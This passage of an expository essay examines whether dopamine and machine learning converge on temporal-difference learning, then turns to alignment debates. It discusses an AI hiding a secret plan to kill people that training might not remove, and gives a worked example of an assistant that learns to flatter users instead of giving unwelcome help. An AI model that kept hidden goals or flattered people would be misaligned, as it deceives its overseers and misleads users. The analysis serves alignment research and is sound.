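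Learning speed is useful to measure because a bent response curve doesn't automatically change it. If a neuron has one learning rate, each repeat of the same reward shrinks its error by the same fraction, whether the error is positive or negative. Different fractions for positive and negative errors would be evidence that the neuron's prediction rises and falls at different speeds. The results modestly support this part of the theory in the cortex, but they don't show that dopamine neurons learn this way.

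### Looking for the predictions in the striatum

If dopamine neurons send out a varied set of errors, some other cells should hold the varied set of predictions. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, looked for these predictions in the striatum. As in the worked example, they compared a gamble that gave either 2 or 6 microlitres of water with a certain reward of 4. Two smells signalled the gamble, two signalled the certain reward, and two signalled no water.

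The mice licked as much before the gamble as before the certain reward, and their faces, pupils and running did not reliably indicate which was coming. A difference in neural activity was therefore unlikely to come from the mice preferring one option or moving differently.

In the preprint, Lowet and colleagues report recordings from 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice. They published the final version in *Nature* in 2025. They first looked for single neurons whose firing changed with the variance of the reward after accounting for the average reward. Surprisingly, they found fewer than the neurons' preferences for particular smells should produce even if no neurons encoded variance.

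They then analysed the activity of whole populations of neurons. The largest pattern, accounting for about 73% of the variation between smells, separated smells that meant water from smells that didn't. The next largest, about 10%, separated the gamble from the certain reward. Two smells that signalled the same distribution also produced more similar activity than two that signalled different distributions with the same average.

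In the most persuasive test, a program learned to use the neurons' activity to tell a smell that predicted a gamble from one that predicted a guaranteed reward. It then did better than chance at telling apart a second pair of such smells. If the neurons had encoded only the smells themselves, learning about the first pair would not have helped with the second.

A distributional code can be present even if few neurons specialise in variance. A predictor with a τ of 0.75 would settle at 0 for the empty smell, 4 for the certain reward and 5 for the gamble, so its activity would mostly follow the average reward and change only slightly with the spread. These changes are hard to detect in one noisy neuron, but they can add up across thousands.

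Changing methods after an unexpected result gives researchers another chance to find what they hoped for. Lowet and colleagues reported the shortage and showed that several population analyses agreed, but those analyses were not independent because they all used the same recordings. A more important limit is that the only two rewarded options differed in variance as well as in the rest of the distribution, so a brain that stored just an average and a separate measure of risk could also pass the test.

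The team's own model builds on the idea that the striatum's D1 cells hold optimistic predictions and its D2 cells pessimistic ones. It adds that D2 cells, unlike D1 cells, fire less as their predictions rise. Compared with the certain reward, the gamble raises a D1 cell's prediction from 4 to 5 and lowers a D2 cell's from 4 to 3, so both cells fire more. Average activity should therefore be slightly higher for the gamble, as the team found. Experiments that imaged and manipulated the two cell types separately also supported this division between optimistic and pessimistic cells.

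The team then destroyed the dopamine inputs to the striatum. The neurons' coding of distributions became disorganised, but their coding of average reward survived. This is good evidence that dopamine helps to maintain information about the spread of rewards. But the survival of the average is hard to explain under the standard theory, in which the brain uses dopamine to learn it. Information about the average may reach the striatum from other parts of the brain, many of which carry value signals. The result doesn't show what individual dopamine neurons signal, since removing dopamine for a long time could disrupt the striatum in other ways.

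### Normalised reward coding

A rival explanation starts from the fact that neurons can't keep firing faster as rewards grow. Kenway Louie's *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* assumes that each cell first converts the reward R into a limited signal:

U(R) = Rⁿ/(σⁿ + Rⁿ)

Researchers call this normalisation, and they have used it to explain responses in vision and many other brain functions. The signal is always below 1, and it reaches one half when R equals σ. When n is above 1, the curve is S-shaped, getting steeper among small rewards and flatter among large ones. The cell then learns by the ordinary rule, with the same learning rate for both kinds of error:

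V ← V + α(U(R) − V)

The gamble between 2 and 6 shows how this can look like distributional learning. Both cells in this example have n = 2, but their values of σ differ.

| | Cell with σ = 2 | Cell with σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal for a reward of 2 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Signal for a reward of 6 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Prediction after learning | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Reversal point | 3.06 | 4.23 |
| τ from the slopes | 0.26 | 0.56 |

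Each cell learns the average of its own signals, and its reversal point is the reward that would produce that average. The cell with σ = 2 is near its limit at 6, so good surprises affect it less than bad ones, and it looks pessimistic, with a low τ and a low reversal point. The cell with σ = 10 looks slightly optimistic, although neither cell has unequal learning rates.

The expectile formula from the earlier example, 2 + 4τ, gives the same reversal points as the table if τ isn't rounded, because each cell keeps learning until its positive and negative errors balance. If an analyst fits one straight line to a cell's responses above the reversal point and another to those below it, that balance is the condition that defines an expectile. So any group of cells will show roughly the link that Dabney and colleagues found, as long as their response curves bend differently and each cell learns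 its own prediction.

Louie simulated 40 such cells with the seven rewards from the mouse experiment. The simulated cells reproduced the varied reversal points and asymmetries, and the link between the two. The decoding method also recovered symmetric, skewed and many-peaked distributions from simulated cells. Louie presents normalisation as a way for the brain to carry out distributional learning, not as a refutation of it. His cells hold information about the distribution because each learns a different summary of the same rewards.

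Normalisation matters more for the question of convergence, because it explains in detail how a distributional code could arise as a by-product. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, and cells could differ simply because some receive stronger reward inputs than others.

### Efficient coding and differences in wiring

In 2024 Heiko Schütt, Dongjae Kim and Wei Ji Ma proposed that dopamine neurons follow efficient coding, a principle that researchers first applied to the senses. Because a neuron has a limited range of firing rates, it can't respond differently to every size of reward. A population of neurons makes better use of its range if some neurons distinguish among small rewards and others among large ones.

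This would make reversal points vary. A neuron suited to large rewards would barely distinguish small ones, so its response could be shallow below its reversal point and steep above it. A neuron suited to small rewards would show the opposite pattern. Efficient coding could therefore produce all three patterns in the mice. The neurons would have to adjust to the range of rewards, so an analyst could learn something about the distribution from them. But their function would be to signal the latest reward precisely, and the animal would not need to predict a distribution.

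Dopamine neurons may also differ because they send signals to different parts of the striatum. Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons*, recorded 52 dopamine neurons in mice that heard a tone and always got a reward two seconds after it began. They used the neurons' positions and the proteins they contained to infer where many of them sent signals. Neurons that probably sent signals to the outer part of the striatum responded strongly to the reward even though it was fully predictable, while those that probably sent signals to the inner part of the upper striatum did not.

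Avvisati and colleagues suggest that the first group consistently underestimates reward. But the simple distributional rule doesn't allow this, because every predictor should converge on the same value for a guaranteed reward, whatever its learning rates. The mice may not have timed the reward exactly or finished learning. The neurons may also have been signalling something other than a prediction error, since 17 of the 52 encoded licking and 8 encoded movement. Some of the variety among dopamine neurons could therefore be unrelated to reward distributions.

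The distributional theory also needs to explain how optimistic errors reach optimistic predictors when dopamine fibres spread widely. *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum* (Matias, 2025), a conference abstract, proposes that widely branching neurons can support a distributional code. If that is right, the brain would need less separate wiring than the simplest version of the theory assumes.

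### Experiments that would separate the theories

The theories make these predictions about dopamine neurons in a task with rewards of unpredictable size:

| Theory | Do reversal points vary? | Do asymmetries vary? | Do the two rise together? | What do the cells learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TD learning with noise | Not reliably | Not reliably | No | The average |
| Distributional learning, with unequal responses in dopamine neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes | The distribution |
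| Distributional learning, with unequal weighting only downstream | Yes | No | No | The distribution |
| Normalised coding with a separate prediction for each cell | Yes | Yes | Yes | The distribution |
| Efficient coding | Yes | Yes | It can produce this | How to report the rewards that occur |

The 2020 recordings count against ordinary TD learning and against the version with unequal weighting only downstream, but they don't separate the other three theories. Making the reward certain would help identify neurons with fixed biases, because their reversal points would remain apart. It wouldn't separate distributional learning from normalised coding, because both predict that all reversal points would gather at that reward.

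A better test would use very small surprises. An experimenter could train mice to expect exactly 4 microlitres and occasionally give them slightly more or less. If a neuron weights positive and negative errors differently, its response should have a kink at 4, and τ should stay the same however small the surprise. If the neuron instead has a normalised response curve, which is smooth and therefore almost straight over a short distance, τ should move towards 0.5 as the surprises get smaller. The experiment would need many trials because the changes in firing would be small.

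Changing the scale of the rewards could also help. In the example above, the cell with σ = 10 had a τ of 0.56 when the rewards were 2 and 6. With rewards of 20 and 60, its τ would fall to 0.20, so the cell would change from optimistic to pessimistic. Dabney and colleagues predict that neurons will keep their order of optimism across tasks. But normalised cells could keep their order too if σ adjusted to the size of recent rewards, as it does in some models of vision. The experimenter would therefore need to test the cells before they adapted to the new scale.

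Learning speed could also distinguish normalised coding from distributional learning, since the basic normalised model has only one learning rate. The monkey results favour unequal rates, but Louie warns that analysts can find unequal rates by mistake if they assume that neurons respond linearly to reward. When he simulated choices made by a normalised learner, a standard model with different learning rates for good and bad surprises fitted them well. Fitting his model to the monkey neurons would show whether it explains them as well as unequal learning rates do.

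To separate distributional learning from efficient coding, researchers need to know what other cells do with the dopamine signal. Removing dopamine causes a loss of distributional information, which favours distributional learning because efficient coding doesn't require the striatum to store a distribution. A more direct test would be the stimulation experiment that Dabney and colleagues proposed, with the animal then choosing between a gamble and a certain reward.

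## What searches find when the algorithm is not specified in advance

If good learners tend to arrive at TD learning, a search for good learners should find it even when nobody specifies it in advance. The recordings discussed so far can't test this well, because researchers compared them with algorithms they already had. But researchers can now use programs to find learning rules by trial and error, fit flexible models to an animal's choices without choosing a learning rule first, and look inside networks trained for other purposes. Each of these searches still starts from parts that someone supplied, and those parts can largely determine the result.

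### Building a learning rule from simple operations

A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. In TD learning the loss is usually the square of the TD error. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) had a program search for a loss instead of choosing one themselves. The program combined up to 20 operations, such as adding, subtracting and taking the largest number in a list. It trained an agent with each combination, kept those whose agents earned the most reward, and changed them at random to make new ones. One search tried about 20,000 candidates in three days.

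Two of the training tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. Starting from random combinations, a search that used both tasks produced this loss:

(Q(now) − (r + γ × best Q(next)))²

Here Q(now) is the estimated value of the action just taken, and best Q(next) is the highest estimate among the actions available next. The quantity being squared is a TD error with its sign reversed. A search that used only the pole task produced the same loss without the discount factor, γ. Both searches reached the highest possible score on their own tasks, so whether the rule included γ depended on the choice of tasks.

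This is a rediscovery, since nobody gave the program the equation, but the researchers supplied nearly all of its parts. Each agent already had a network that produced one number per action, and the agent usually chose the action with the highest number. The loss could use that network, a slower-changing copy of it, the reward, the next situation and the discount factor. The program only had to find a way to combine them.

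The format also excluded the main alternative, Monte Carlo estimation, which adds up the rewards of a whole episode. Each loss had access to only one step of experience at a time, so an agent could learn about later rewards only by bootstrapping, which means using its estimate for the next situation. The result therefore shows that bootstrapping works better than ignoring later rewards, but the search did not test it against Monte Carlo estimation.

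Co-Reyes and colleagues acknowledge that their search covers only methods close to DQN, the deep network that learned to play Atari games from TD errors. *Policy Gradient RL Algorithms as Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2020) shows how narrow that range is. It had to add four operations to the search language and change the inputs in five ways to express five well-known methods that adjust an agent's policy directly.

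Some of the searches started from DQN's loss, and one of them improved on it by adding a small penalty:

δ² + 0.1 × Q(now)

The penalty makes the value estimates too low. If the reward plus the discounted next estimate comes to 10, the loss is smallest at Q = 9.95. Each estimate also feeds into the one before it, so over a long series of steps the shortfall grows to 0.05/(1 − γ), or 5 when γ is 0.99. The agents underestimated values substantially, yet they matched or beat DQN on almost every task. This is probably because the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the penalty counteracts the error from picking it.

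Even within a format that favoured TD learning, the search moved away from the textbook rule when it had a good starting point. An agent using the new rule would still have an average TD error of 0.05 after it finished learning. If evolution had optimised the brain's rule in the same way, dopamine neurons might not return exactly to baseline for a fully predicted reward.

### Predictions with no assigned meaning

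*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) also did not define value in advance. In each situation, the agents produced action probabilities and 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. A second network served as the learning rule and used a stretch of the agent's experience to determine how to change both the probabilities and the 30 numbers. The researchers adjusted this second network to increase the rewards that many agents earned in small grid worlds and in tasks with delayed rewards.

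The rule came to use the 30 numbers much like values, although nothing required it to use them at all. Some became large near rewards first and then in neighbouring situations. A simple network could recover an agent's true values from the 30 numbers almost as accurately as from values learned by TD(λ). It could also recover the values that would apply if the agent cared less about the distant future, which it couldn't do from TD(λ)'s single number. When the researchers supplied a TD(λ) value and used the search to find only the rule for changing the policy, the agents did worse.

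This result is better evidence for convergence than the evolved loss, because what to predict was left to the search, as well as how to use the prediction. The search produced bootstrapping, but with a richer set of predictions than TD learning uses. The resulting rule also worked on Atari games, which were not used in the search, and agents trained with it beat human scores on 14 of them.

The design still pushed the search towards bootstrapping. The rule updated the agent after every 20 steps, while some episodes lasted 2,000. If the reward is steady and the discount factor is 0.995, about 90% (0.995²⁰) of a situation's value lies more than 20 steps ahead, so a rule that didn't use predictions would miss most of it. The researchers also gave the rule the predictions for each situation and the next one together, the two predictions that a TD error compares.

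Animals may be in the same position, since they can't wait until the end of their lives to learn. If so, the 20-step limit makes the search more realistic. But because of that limit, the result supports only the claim that learners tend to bootstrap if they must update long before the outcome arrives.

The search is poor evidence for convergence on distributional learning. Oh and colleagues required the 30 numbers to form a probability distribution, partly because distributional reinforcement learning had been successful. They needed this requirement and several other aids to keep the search stable.

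A larger search found a rule that departs further from standard values. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for an article in *Nature*, describes DiscoRL, a rule discovered from the experience of agents playing 57 Atari games. The rule then did well on games from other collections, and a version trained on more kinds of games did better still. Its agents made additional predictions with no assigned meaning, which came to identify large rewards that were about to arrive and how uncertain the agent's policy would soon be. Neither is a value in the usual sense, although an agent could learn either by bootstrapping. If machine-made rules keep improving by predicting such things, a brain that predicts only value would look less like a good solution.

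### A search that forbids TD errors

If few methods can solve hard learning problems, a search that excludes the best-known one should do badly. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) ran such a search in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. They had language models write complete learning rules as code, but banned TD errors, bootstrapped values and designs in which a learned value guides changes to the policy. A program trained agents with each rule on five tasks, kept the better rules, and had the language models rewrite or combine them.

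The two best rules both relied on planning. The agent first learned a model of what its actions lead to, then used the model to look a few steps ahead and trained its policy on the results. The table compares one of these rules with the best of four standard value-learning methods. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Best standard method | Planning rule |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a weak car up a hill | −128 | −106 |
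| Swimming | 95 | 248 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 250 | 241 |
| Swinging up a jointed pendulum | −62 | −91 |
| Running on two legs | 4,989 | 2,408 |
| Walking on two legs | 4,595 | 1,604 |

So these tasks can be learned without TD errors, though the standard methods did two to three times better at running and walking. The comparison also somewhat favours the planning rule, because Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the evolved rules' internal settings beforehand and scored each method by its best performance during training. Agents with evolved rules often got worse after reaching their best.

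They then added a value estimate, learned by one-step TD, to the end of each plan. Scores fell on all three tasks they tried (from 241 to 195 on the spacecraft task, for example) but varied less from run to run. The test is narrow because they kept every other setting that had suited the planner without values. Still, it suggests that TD learning's usefulness depends on what else a learner can do, so an animal that can plan may get less from TD errors than one that can't.

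The language models had presumably read a great deal about reinforcement learning, so the search started with prior knowledge of the field. Sygkounas and colleagues say that the rules recombine known mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new kind of update. Because they banned TD learning, the search can't show whether TD learning would have outperformed the other rules if it had been allowed.

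### Models fitted to choices

Another approach is to infer a learning rule from animals' behavior. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) used networks that carry only a few numbers from one trial to the next. Before each choice, the network receives the animal's last action, the situation that followed and the reward, then updates its numbers and predicts the choice. The researchers trained it to predict accurately, without requiring its numbers to represent values or be updated using a prediction error.

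These networks predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice better than over 30 established models, including many versions of reinforcement learning. This held in every animal dataset, even when a network carried no more numbers than the model it was compared with. Two numbers were enough for monkeys in a task where the better option switched from time to time, while four worked best for mice in a more complicated task.

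The networks typically had 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for the standard models, which made overfitting a concern. The researchers therefore tested each network on trials it hadn't trained on. They also simulated animals that followed reinforcement learning or Bayesian models, and the networks predicted those animals' choices only as well as the model that had produced them. The networks' advantage with real animals suggests that the standard models leave something out.

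Ji-An and colleagues plotted how much each outcome changed an animal's preference against how strong the preference already was. In a standard value learner with a learning rate of 0.2, a reward of 1 raises a value of 0.4 by 0.12 and a value of 0.8 by 0.04, so the change shrinks linearly as the value rises. In the fitted networks, by contrast, the learning rate varied, the tendency to repeat earlier choices depended on the current preference, and there were other patterns that the standard models had missed.

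These results count against the simplest reinforcement-learning models as complete descriptions of behaviour. They are weaker evidence about prediction errors, because a learner could still use a prediction error with a varying learning rate. They provide very little evidence about TD errors in particular. In three of the six tasks, each choice led directly to an outcome, so there were no successive predictions to compare. A network's numbers can also represent a preference for one action over another, which a learner could have whether it learns values or only adjusts its policy.

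The networks also beat the established models on people's choices, though the best ones needed 5 to 20 numbers. Each person had completed only 150 to 200 trials, so the researchers first trained a large network on everyone's choices and then used it to train a small one for each person. Without the large network, the small networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per person to beat the established models.

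Kevin Miller and colleagues had taken a related approach in 2023, penalising a network for carrying information from one trial to the next. The penalty encourages the network to keep a few separate quantities that researchers can interpret one at a time. On simulated choices, the method recovered the form of the models that had generated them. On data from rats choosing between two options, it produced simple, readable models. Because the method can recover a value learner without assuming one, it tests for value learning more fairly than a method that builds in that assumption.

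Researchers can also have a language model write the theory as a program. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes the general method, in which a language model proposes code that researchers run and fit to human or animal data. Pablo Samuel Castro, Miller and colleagues reported in 2025 that programs found this way predicted the choices of humans, rats and fruit flies better than the best existing model for each species. People can read such a program to check whether it computes a prediction error. But finding one would be weak evidence of an independent discovery, since the language model's training data probably included thousands of programs that compute one.

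Fitted models also don't show why an animal learns as it does. To study that, researchers can train networks to perform a task well and then compare them with people. In *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing*, networks without extra constraints adopted an optimal strategy that differed substantially from what people did, so sharing a problem was not enough to produce the same solution. The network that behaved most like people had the constraints that the researchers had inferred from human behaviour, including a processing bottleneck and limits on working memory. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025) trained networks to reproduce the characteristic errors of humans and animals, which produced activity that resembled recordings from macaques.

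### TD signals inside trained networks

If a network developed TD errors while learning something else, that would seem to be good evidence for convergence. Botvinick and colleagues describe how, in 2018, Jane Wang and others used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks on many related tasks, such as choosing between options with different chances of reward. After training, the networks could adapt to a new task of the same kind without further changes to their connections, because the slow learning procedure had produced a faster one in the networks' activity.

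The faster procedure learned from reward, but good performance alone doesn't show that it computed TD errors, because a network can learn from reward in many ways. The training also required the network to use past rewards to make better choices, so it could succeed only through some kind of reinforcement learning. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a brain might contain two learning procedures, in which case dopamine recordings might reveal only one.

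Botvinick and colleagues also describe a network that Francis Song and others trained on a juice-choosing task modelled on one used with monkeys. Some of its units tracked the value of the chosen juice, others the value of one particular juice, and others which juice the network had chosen. Neurons in the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex had shown similar patterns. The task depends on all of these quantities, so many different learning rules could have produced units that track them.

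TD errors are more surprising in language models, whose basic training only rewards predicting text. Can Demircan and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 simple decision tasks in written form and found that its choices improved as rewards accumulated in the text. Using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many separate features, they found features that closely followed TD errors and action values. Altering these features disrupted the model's learning and its other value-related features, which suggests that the model was using them.

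The researchers searched the model specifically for TD learning, although its training was not aimed at producing it. They chose reward tasks, calculated TD errors with a standard algorithm and looked for features that matched. With so many features to check, some would probably match by chance. The interventions are therefore the more important evidence, because altering a feature that matched by chance would usually have no such specific effect.

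Even so, the interventions don't rule out other quantities that resemble TD errors in these tasks, just as several theories fit the classic dopamine recordings. A language model is not fully independent of human ideas, because its training text includes explanations of TD learning, code that runs it, and many descriptions of people responding to good and bad surprises. It might have learned to compute TD errors because they help predict text about learners who use something like TD learning. That would still be an interesting finding about language models, but weak evidence that separate learners converge on TD errors.

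### The grid-cell dispute

Neuroscientists have already debated at length whether a brain-like pattern in a network is a discovery or a result of the design. As an animal moves around, grid cells in a brain area called the entorhinal cortex fire at places that form a triangular lattice. In 2018 Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to keep track of its position from its own movements. Some of its units developed grid-like firing patterns, and Botvinick and colleagues cite the work as showing that such patterns can improve navigation. Other groups reported similar results. The natural conclusion was that brains and networks had both developed these patterns because they are a good way to track position.

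In 2022 Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete challenged this conclusion by training thousands of networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. The training signals represented position by imitating place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Grids appeared reliably only when the imitation cells had a particular shape and width. Schaeffer's group argued that researchers had made such choices after the fact to get grid cells, and that these choices mattered more than the task.

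Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and colleagues, who had built one of the disputed models, replied the same year. In 2019 they had published a mathematical theory of when grids should form. They argued that the new results agreed with it, since grids appeared where the theory predicted them and nowhere else. On this view, the success rate across thousands of networks was low mostly because many of them had settings that the theory had already ruled out. They also argued that their networks explained recordings from the entorhinal cortex well.

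The reply is a good defence of the theory, because predicting failures as well as successes makes for a severe test. It is a weaker defence of convergence. If many networks track position well without grids, then the task alone doesn't lead to grids, and the explanation has to include the form of the training signal. The brain might have that form for a good reason, but this needs its own evidence. (Yamins and Nayebi, whose theorems support the idea that hard tasks leave few solutions, were among the authors of the reply.)

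Searches for learning rules have the same weakness. Researchers have sensible reasons to supply successive predictions and a discount factor, but these make TD learning a more likely result, just as the imitation place cells made grids more likely. A possible remedy is to vary the supplied parts and report how often TD learning appears. Co-Reyes and colleagues took a small step in this direction when they changed the number of training tasks and the discount factor disappeared from the resulting rule.

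### How much the open searches add

The searches make one part of the convergence argument more plausible, namely that bootstrapping is useful in practice. Two quite different methods produced it, and in one of them the predictions had no assigned meaning. If bootstrapping were useful only in theory, or if engineers used it only out of habit, searches that select for reward would have been unlikely to keep it.

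The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the result was anyway. Suppose a search that supplies successive predictions has a 0.9 chance of producing bootstrapping if very few learning rules work well, and a 0.6 chance if many do. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5. These numbers are invented, but the second probability can't be very low when the format excludes Monte Carlo estimation or the learner sees only 20 steps at a time. The planning rules are direct evidence that other methods work, at least on fairly simple tasks.

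A more informative search would give each candidate rule whole episodes as well as single steps, and would not set aside a network for values. Researchers could run it in some worlds where many paths lead to the same place and in others where paths never cross. According to Cheikhi and Russo's mathematics, TD learning should have a large advantage in the first kind of world and little or none in the second. If bootstrapping appeared mainly where paths cross, that would be much better evidence that TD learning is a solution to a particular problem. Neuroscientists could then ask whether the animals they record from face that problem.

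## What alignment arguments take from the matches

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, call alignment urgent because people increasingly delegate consequential tasks to AI agents. Some researchers have used the resemblance between dopamine and reinforcement learning to predict how hard alignment will be. One has used the resemblance to argue that simple learning programs already deserve a little moral concern.

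Some alignment arguments require only that dopamine follows prediction errors, while others depend on a shared algorithm or on convergence. In this debate, "values" can mean either the things a person cares about, such as friendship or honesty, or the forecasts of reward used in reinforcement learning.

### Whether reinforcement could give an AI human values

Shard theory tries to explain how people come to care about things. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), illustrates it with friendship. When a person sees her friend smile, her brain's reward centre activates. Her brain then strengthens and generalises the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a lasting influence on her decisions that is active only in some situations. Shard theorists call such an influence a shard,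 and they think human values consist of shards.

Quintin Pope is one of the leading researchers behind the theory. When he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), the host described it as a perspective on alignment that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. The hopeful argument that people draw from it runs as follows:

1. People come to care about things because rewards strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them.
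2. AI training resembles this kind of learning in the ways that matter.
3. An AI with suitable training could therefore come to care about similar things.

The first premise requires only that the brain use rewards to change itself, and the experiments in which artificial dopamine bursts drive learning are good evidence that it does. The brain doesn't have to compute TD errors, because a learner that stores no values and only adjusts how often it repeats an action would also strengthen whatever led to reward. The premise is weaker where it moves from simple rewards to adult values, because a mouse learning to lick for water is very different from a person learning to care about justice. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compared the theory with research on human learning and found that its emphasis on context fits conditioning well. But the theory leaves out top-down influences, which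 may make what a person learns less dependent on the situation where she learned it.

The second premise requires only roughly the same algorithm, but it is unclear how close the match must be. Burke's mice needed only about a tenth as many pairings of a tone with sugar water to learn when the pairings were ten times as far apart. Suppose two children spend equal time with a parent, and one is praised ten times as often. If children learned from praise as those mice learned from sugar water, both would come to value the parent's company at about the same speed. A machine with a fixed learning rate would learn about ten times as fast from the more frequent praise. Mice are a poor guide to children, but the example shows how a difference in the learning rule could change which experiences matter most. If TD learning is only approximately right, the hopeful conclusion still broadly holds, but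 predictions about which training would produce which values become much less reliable.

### Whether an AI is easier to shape than a child

In 2023 Nora Belrose and Pope published an essay called "AI is easy to control", in which they put the risk that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, quotes much of their reasoning in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). Their comparison between AI systems and children has four steps:

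1. Adults shape children with crude tools. They set an example, and they give rewards and punishments that suit children's innate drives, but they can't edit a child's brain.
2. Even so, most people absorb the values of their culture and are reasonably kind to others.
3. AI developers have much better tools. They can read and change every connection in a network, control what it experiences and repeat an experiment as often as they like.
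4. Developers should therefore find it easier to give an AI good values than parents find it with a child.

Belrose and Pope summarize the third step as "we are the innate reward system" for AIs. They acknowledge that child-rearing often fails and that many people are selfish when they can get away with it.

This argument depends little on the dopamine match. It assumes that rewards can shape what a learner cares about, and it would be just as strong if dopamine neurons followed some rule other than TD learning. Its third step even relies on a difference between brains and machines, because developers can use gradient descent, which changes each connection in the direction that improves the network's performance.

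Byrnes disputes the second step. In his view, most people are kind because of innate drives to be sociable, to fit in and to imitate those they admire. He finds it almost as absurd to credit parents with their children's kindness as with their children's four-chambered hearts. The comparison goes a little far, since values, unlike hearts, vary across cultures. But an innate wish to fit in could explain that variation, and an AI doesn't come with that wish. If innate drives are the main reason children become kind, success with children is weak evidence of what developers could achieve by rewarding an AI.

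Byrnes also doubts that developers supply anything like humans' innate drives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers turn people's judgments of a model's answers into rewards, which capture the preferences of adults. Innate drives are much more primitive. Byrnes suspects that the one behind laughter involves hormone levels and obscure signals in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and has little in common with an adult's sense of humour. He accepts that this doesn't show that RLHF fails, but it removes the parallel with human upbringing as a reason to expect success.

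TD learning matters most in a dispute about whether training would remove an AI's secret plans. Belrose and Pope argue that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would take apart the circuitry behind the plan and reuse it to improve performance. Byrnes replies that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He tentatively suggests that this is because TD learning does most of the editing of desires in brains and in AI systems built like them, and is much cruder than gradient descent.

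The TD rule gives this some support. It corrects the value of a situation the learner has just left, so a learner that never enters a situation keeps its old expectations about it. But the brain may also keep a desire simply because it causes no trouble. Similarly, gradient descent removes a plan only if doing so improves performance in training. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that a smart AI could do well on many different reward functions while having any of a wide range of goals. If so, training would put little pressure on the goals. The outcome depends on how much a hidden plan reduces the network's performance in training, and dopamine recordings provide no evidence about that.

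### One learning rule, opposite values

Two learners can use the same learning rule to pursue opposite goals. Suppose agents A and B both use the TD rule with a learning rate of 0.1, and both initially assign a value of zero to a stranger's smile. A's reward function gives +1 for a smile and B's gives −1. The smile ends the trial, so there is no later value to include, and the error is the reward minus the current value.

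| Trial | A's error | A's value afterwards | B's error | B's value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00 | +0.10 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| 2 | +0.90 | +0.19 | −0.90 | −0.19 |
| 5 | +0.66 | +0.41 | −0.66 | −0.41 |
| 10 | +0.39 | +0.65 | −0.39 | −0.65 |
| 20 | +0.14 | +0.88 | −0.14 | −0.88 |

After n trials, A's value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ and B's is −(1 − 0.9ⁿ), so after 20 trials they are about +0.88 and −0.88. On every trial, their errors are equal in size and opposite in sign. If the agents can choose between a smile and an outcome worth nothing, A will seek smiles and B will avoid them. A neuroscientist who recorded both and fitted a learning rule to each would get the same formula and learning rate. She could correctly report that both brains compute TD errors, but no one could tell from that report that one agent likes company and the other doesn't.

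An argument from a shared learning rule to shared values therefore needs another premise, that the two learners get similar rewards for similar things. The recordings can't establish this. Most of the experiments used water or juice, which thirsty animals want anyway, so they don't show what makes a person care about strangers.

### The gap between the reward and what a learner wants

Sharing the reward function as well would not be enough. An assistant might get a reward of 1 whenever it helps a user, and every user it helps during training might also look pleased. The assistant would predict reward by adding two weights, one for "the user got help" and one for "the user looks pleased". As in Rescorla and Wagner's rule, both weights would change in proportion to the same error. If pleased faces are easier to notice, their weight might have a learning rate of 0.08 and the weight for help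 0.02.

The two rates add up to 0.1, so this assistant's total prediction follows the same path as agent A's and reaches 0.88 after 20 trials. Four-fifths of that, about 0.70, comes from pleased faces, and the other 0.18 comes from help. When the assistant has to choose between flattering a user and telling her an unwelcome truth that would help her, it predicts 0.70 from flattery and 0.18 from the truth, so it flatters her.

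A second assistant that noticed help more easily than faces would have the two weights reversed and would tell the truth. It would have the same reward function and experiences as the first and make the same prediction errors on all 20 trials, so a developer could not tell from those errors which assistant she had.

Further training can correct the first assistant if the reward still depends on real help. The first time the assistant flatters a user, it gets no reward, so the error is −0.70 and the weight for pleased faces starts to fall. But if the reward comes from the user's rating, flattery gets a reward of 1, the error is +0.30, and the weight rises. The correction also requires the assistant to make its mistake in training, where someone can catch it and the harm is small.

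### Byrnes's argument for danger

Byrnes shares many of shard theory's starting points and arrives at a warning. He first published his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* in early 2022 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly an AI that can do whatever people can). *A new version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" is out!* presents his latest revision, which draws on essays he wrote in 2025. The core of the argument is this:

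1. The human brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning. It learns how the world works and uses that knowledge to plan.
2. The brain's reward function, centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the direct or indirect source of all human desires, including compassion and the love of justice.
3. If programmers build an AI that learns in a similar way, they will have to write its reward function themselves.
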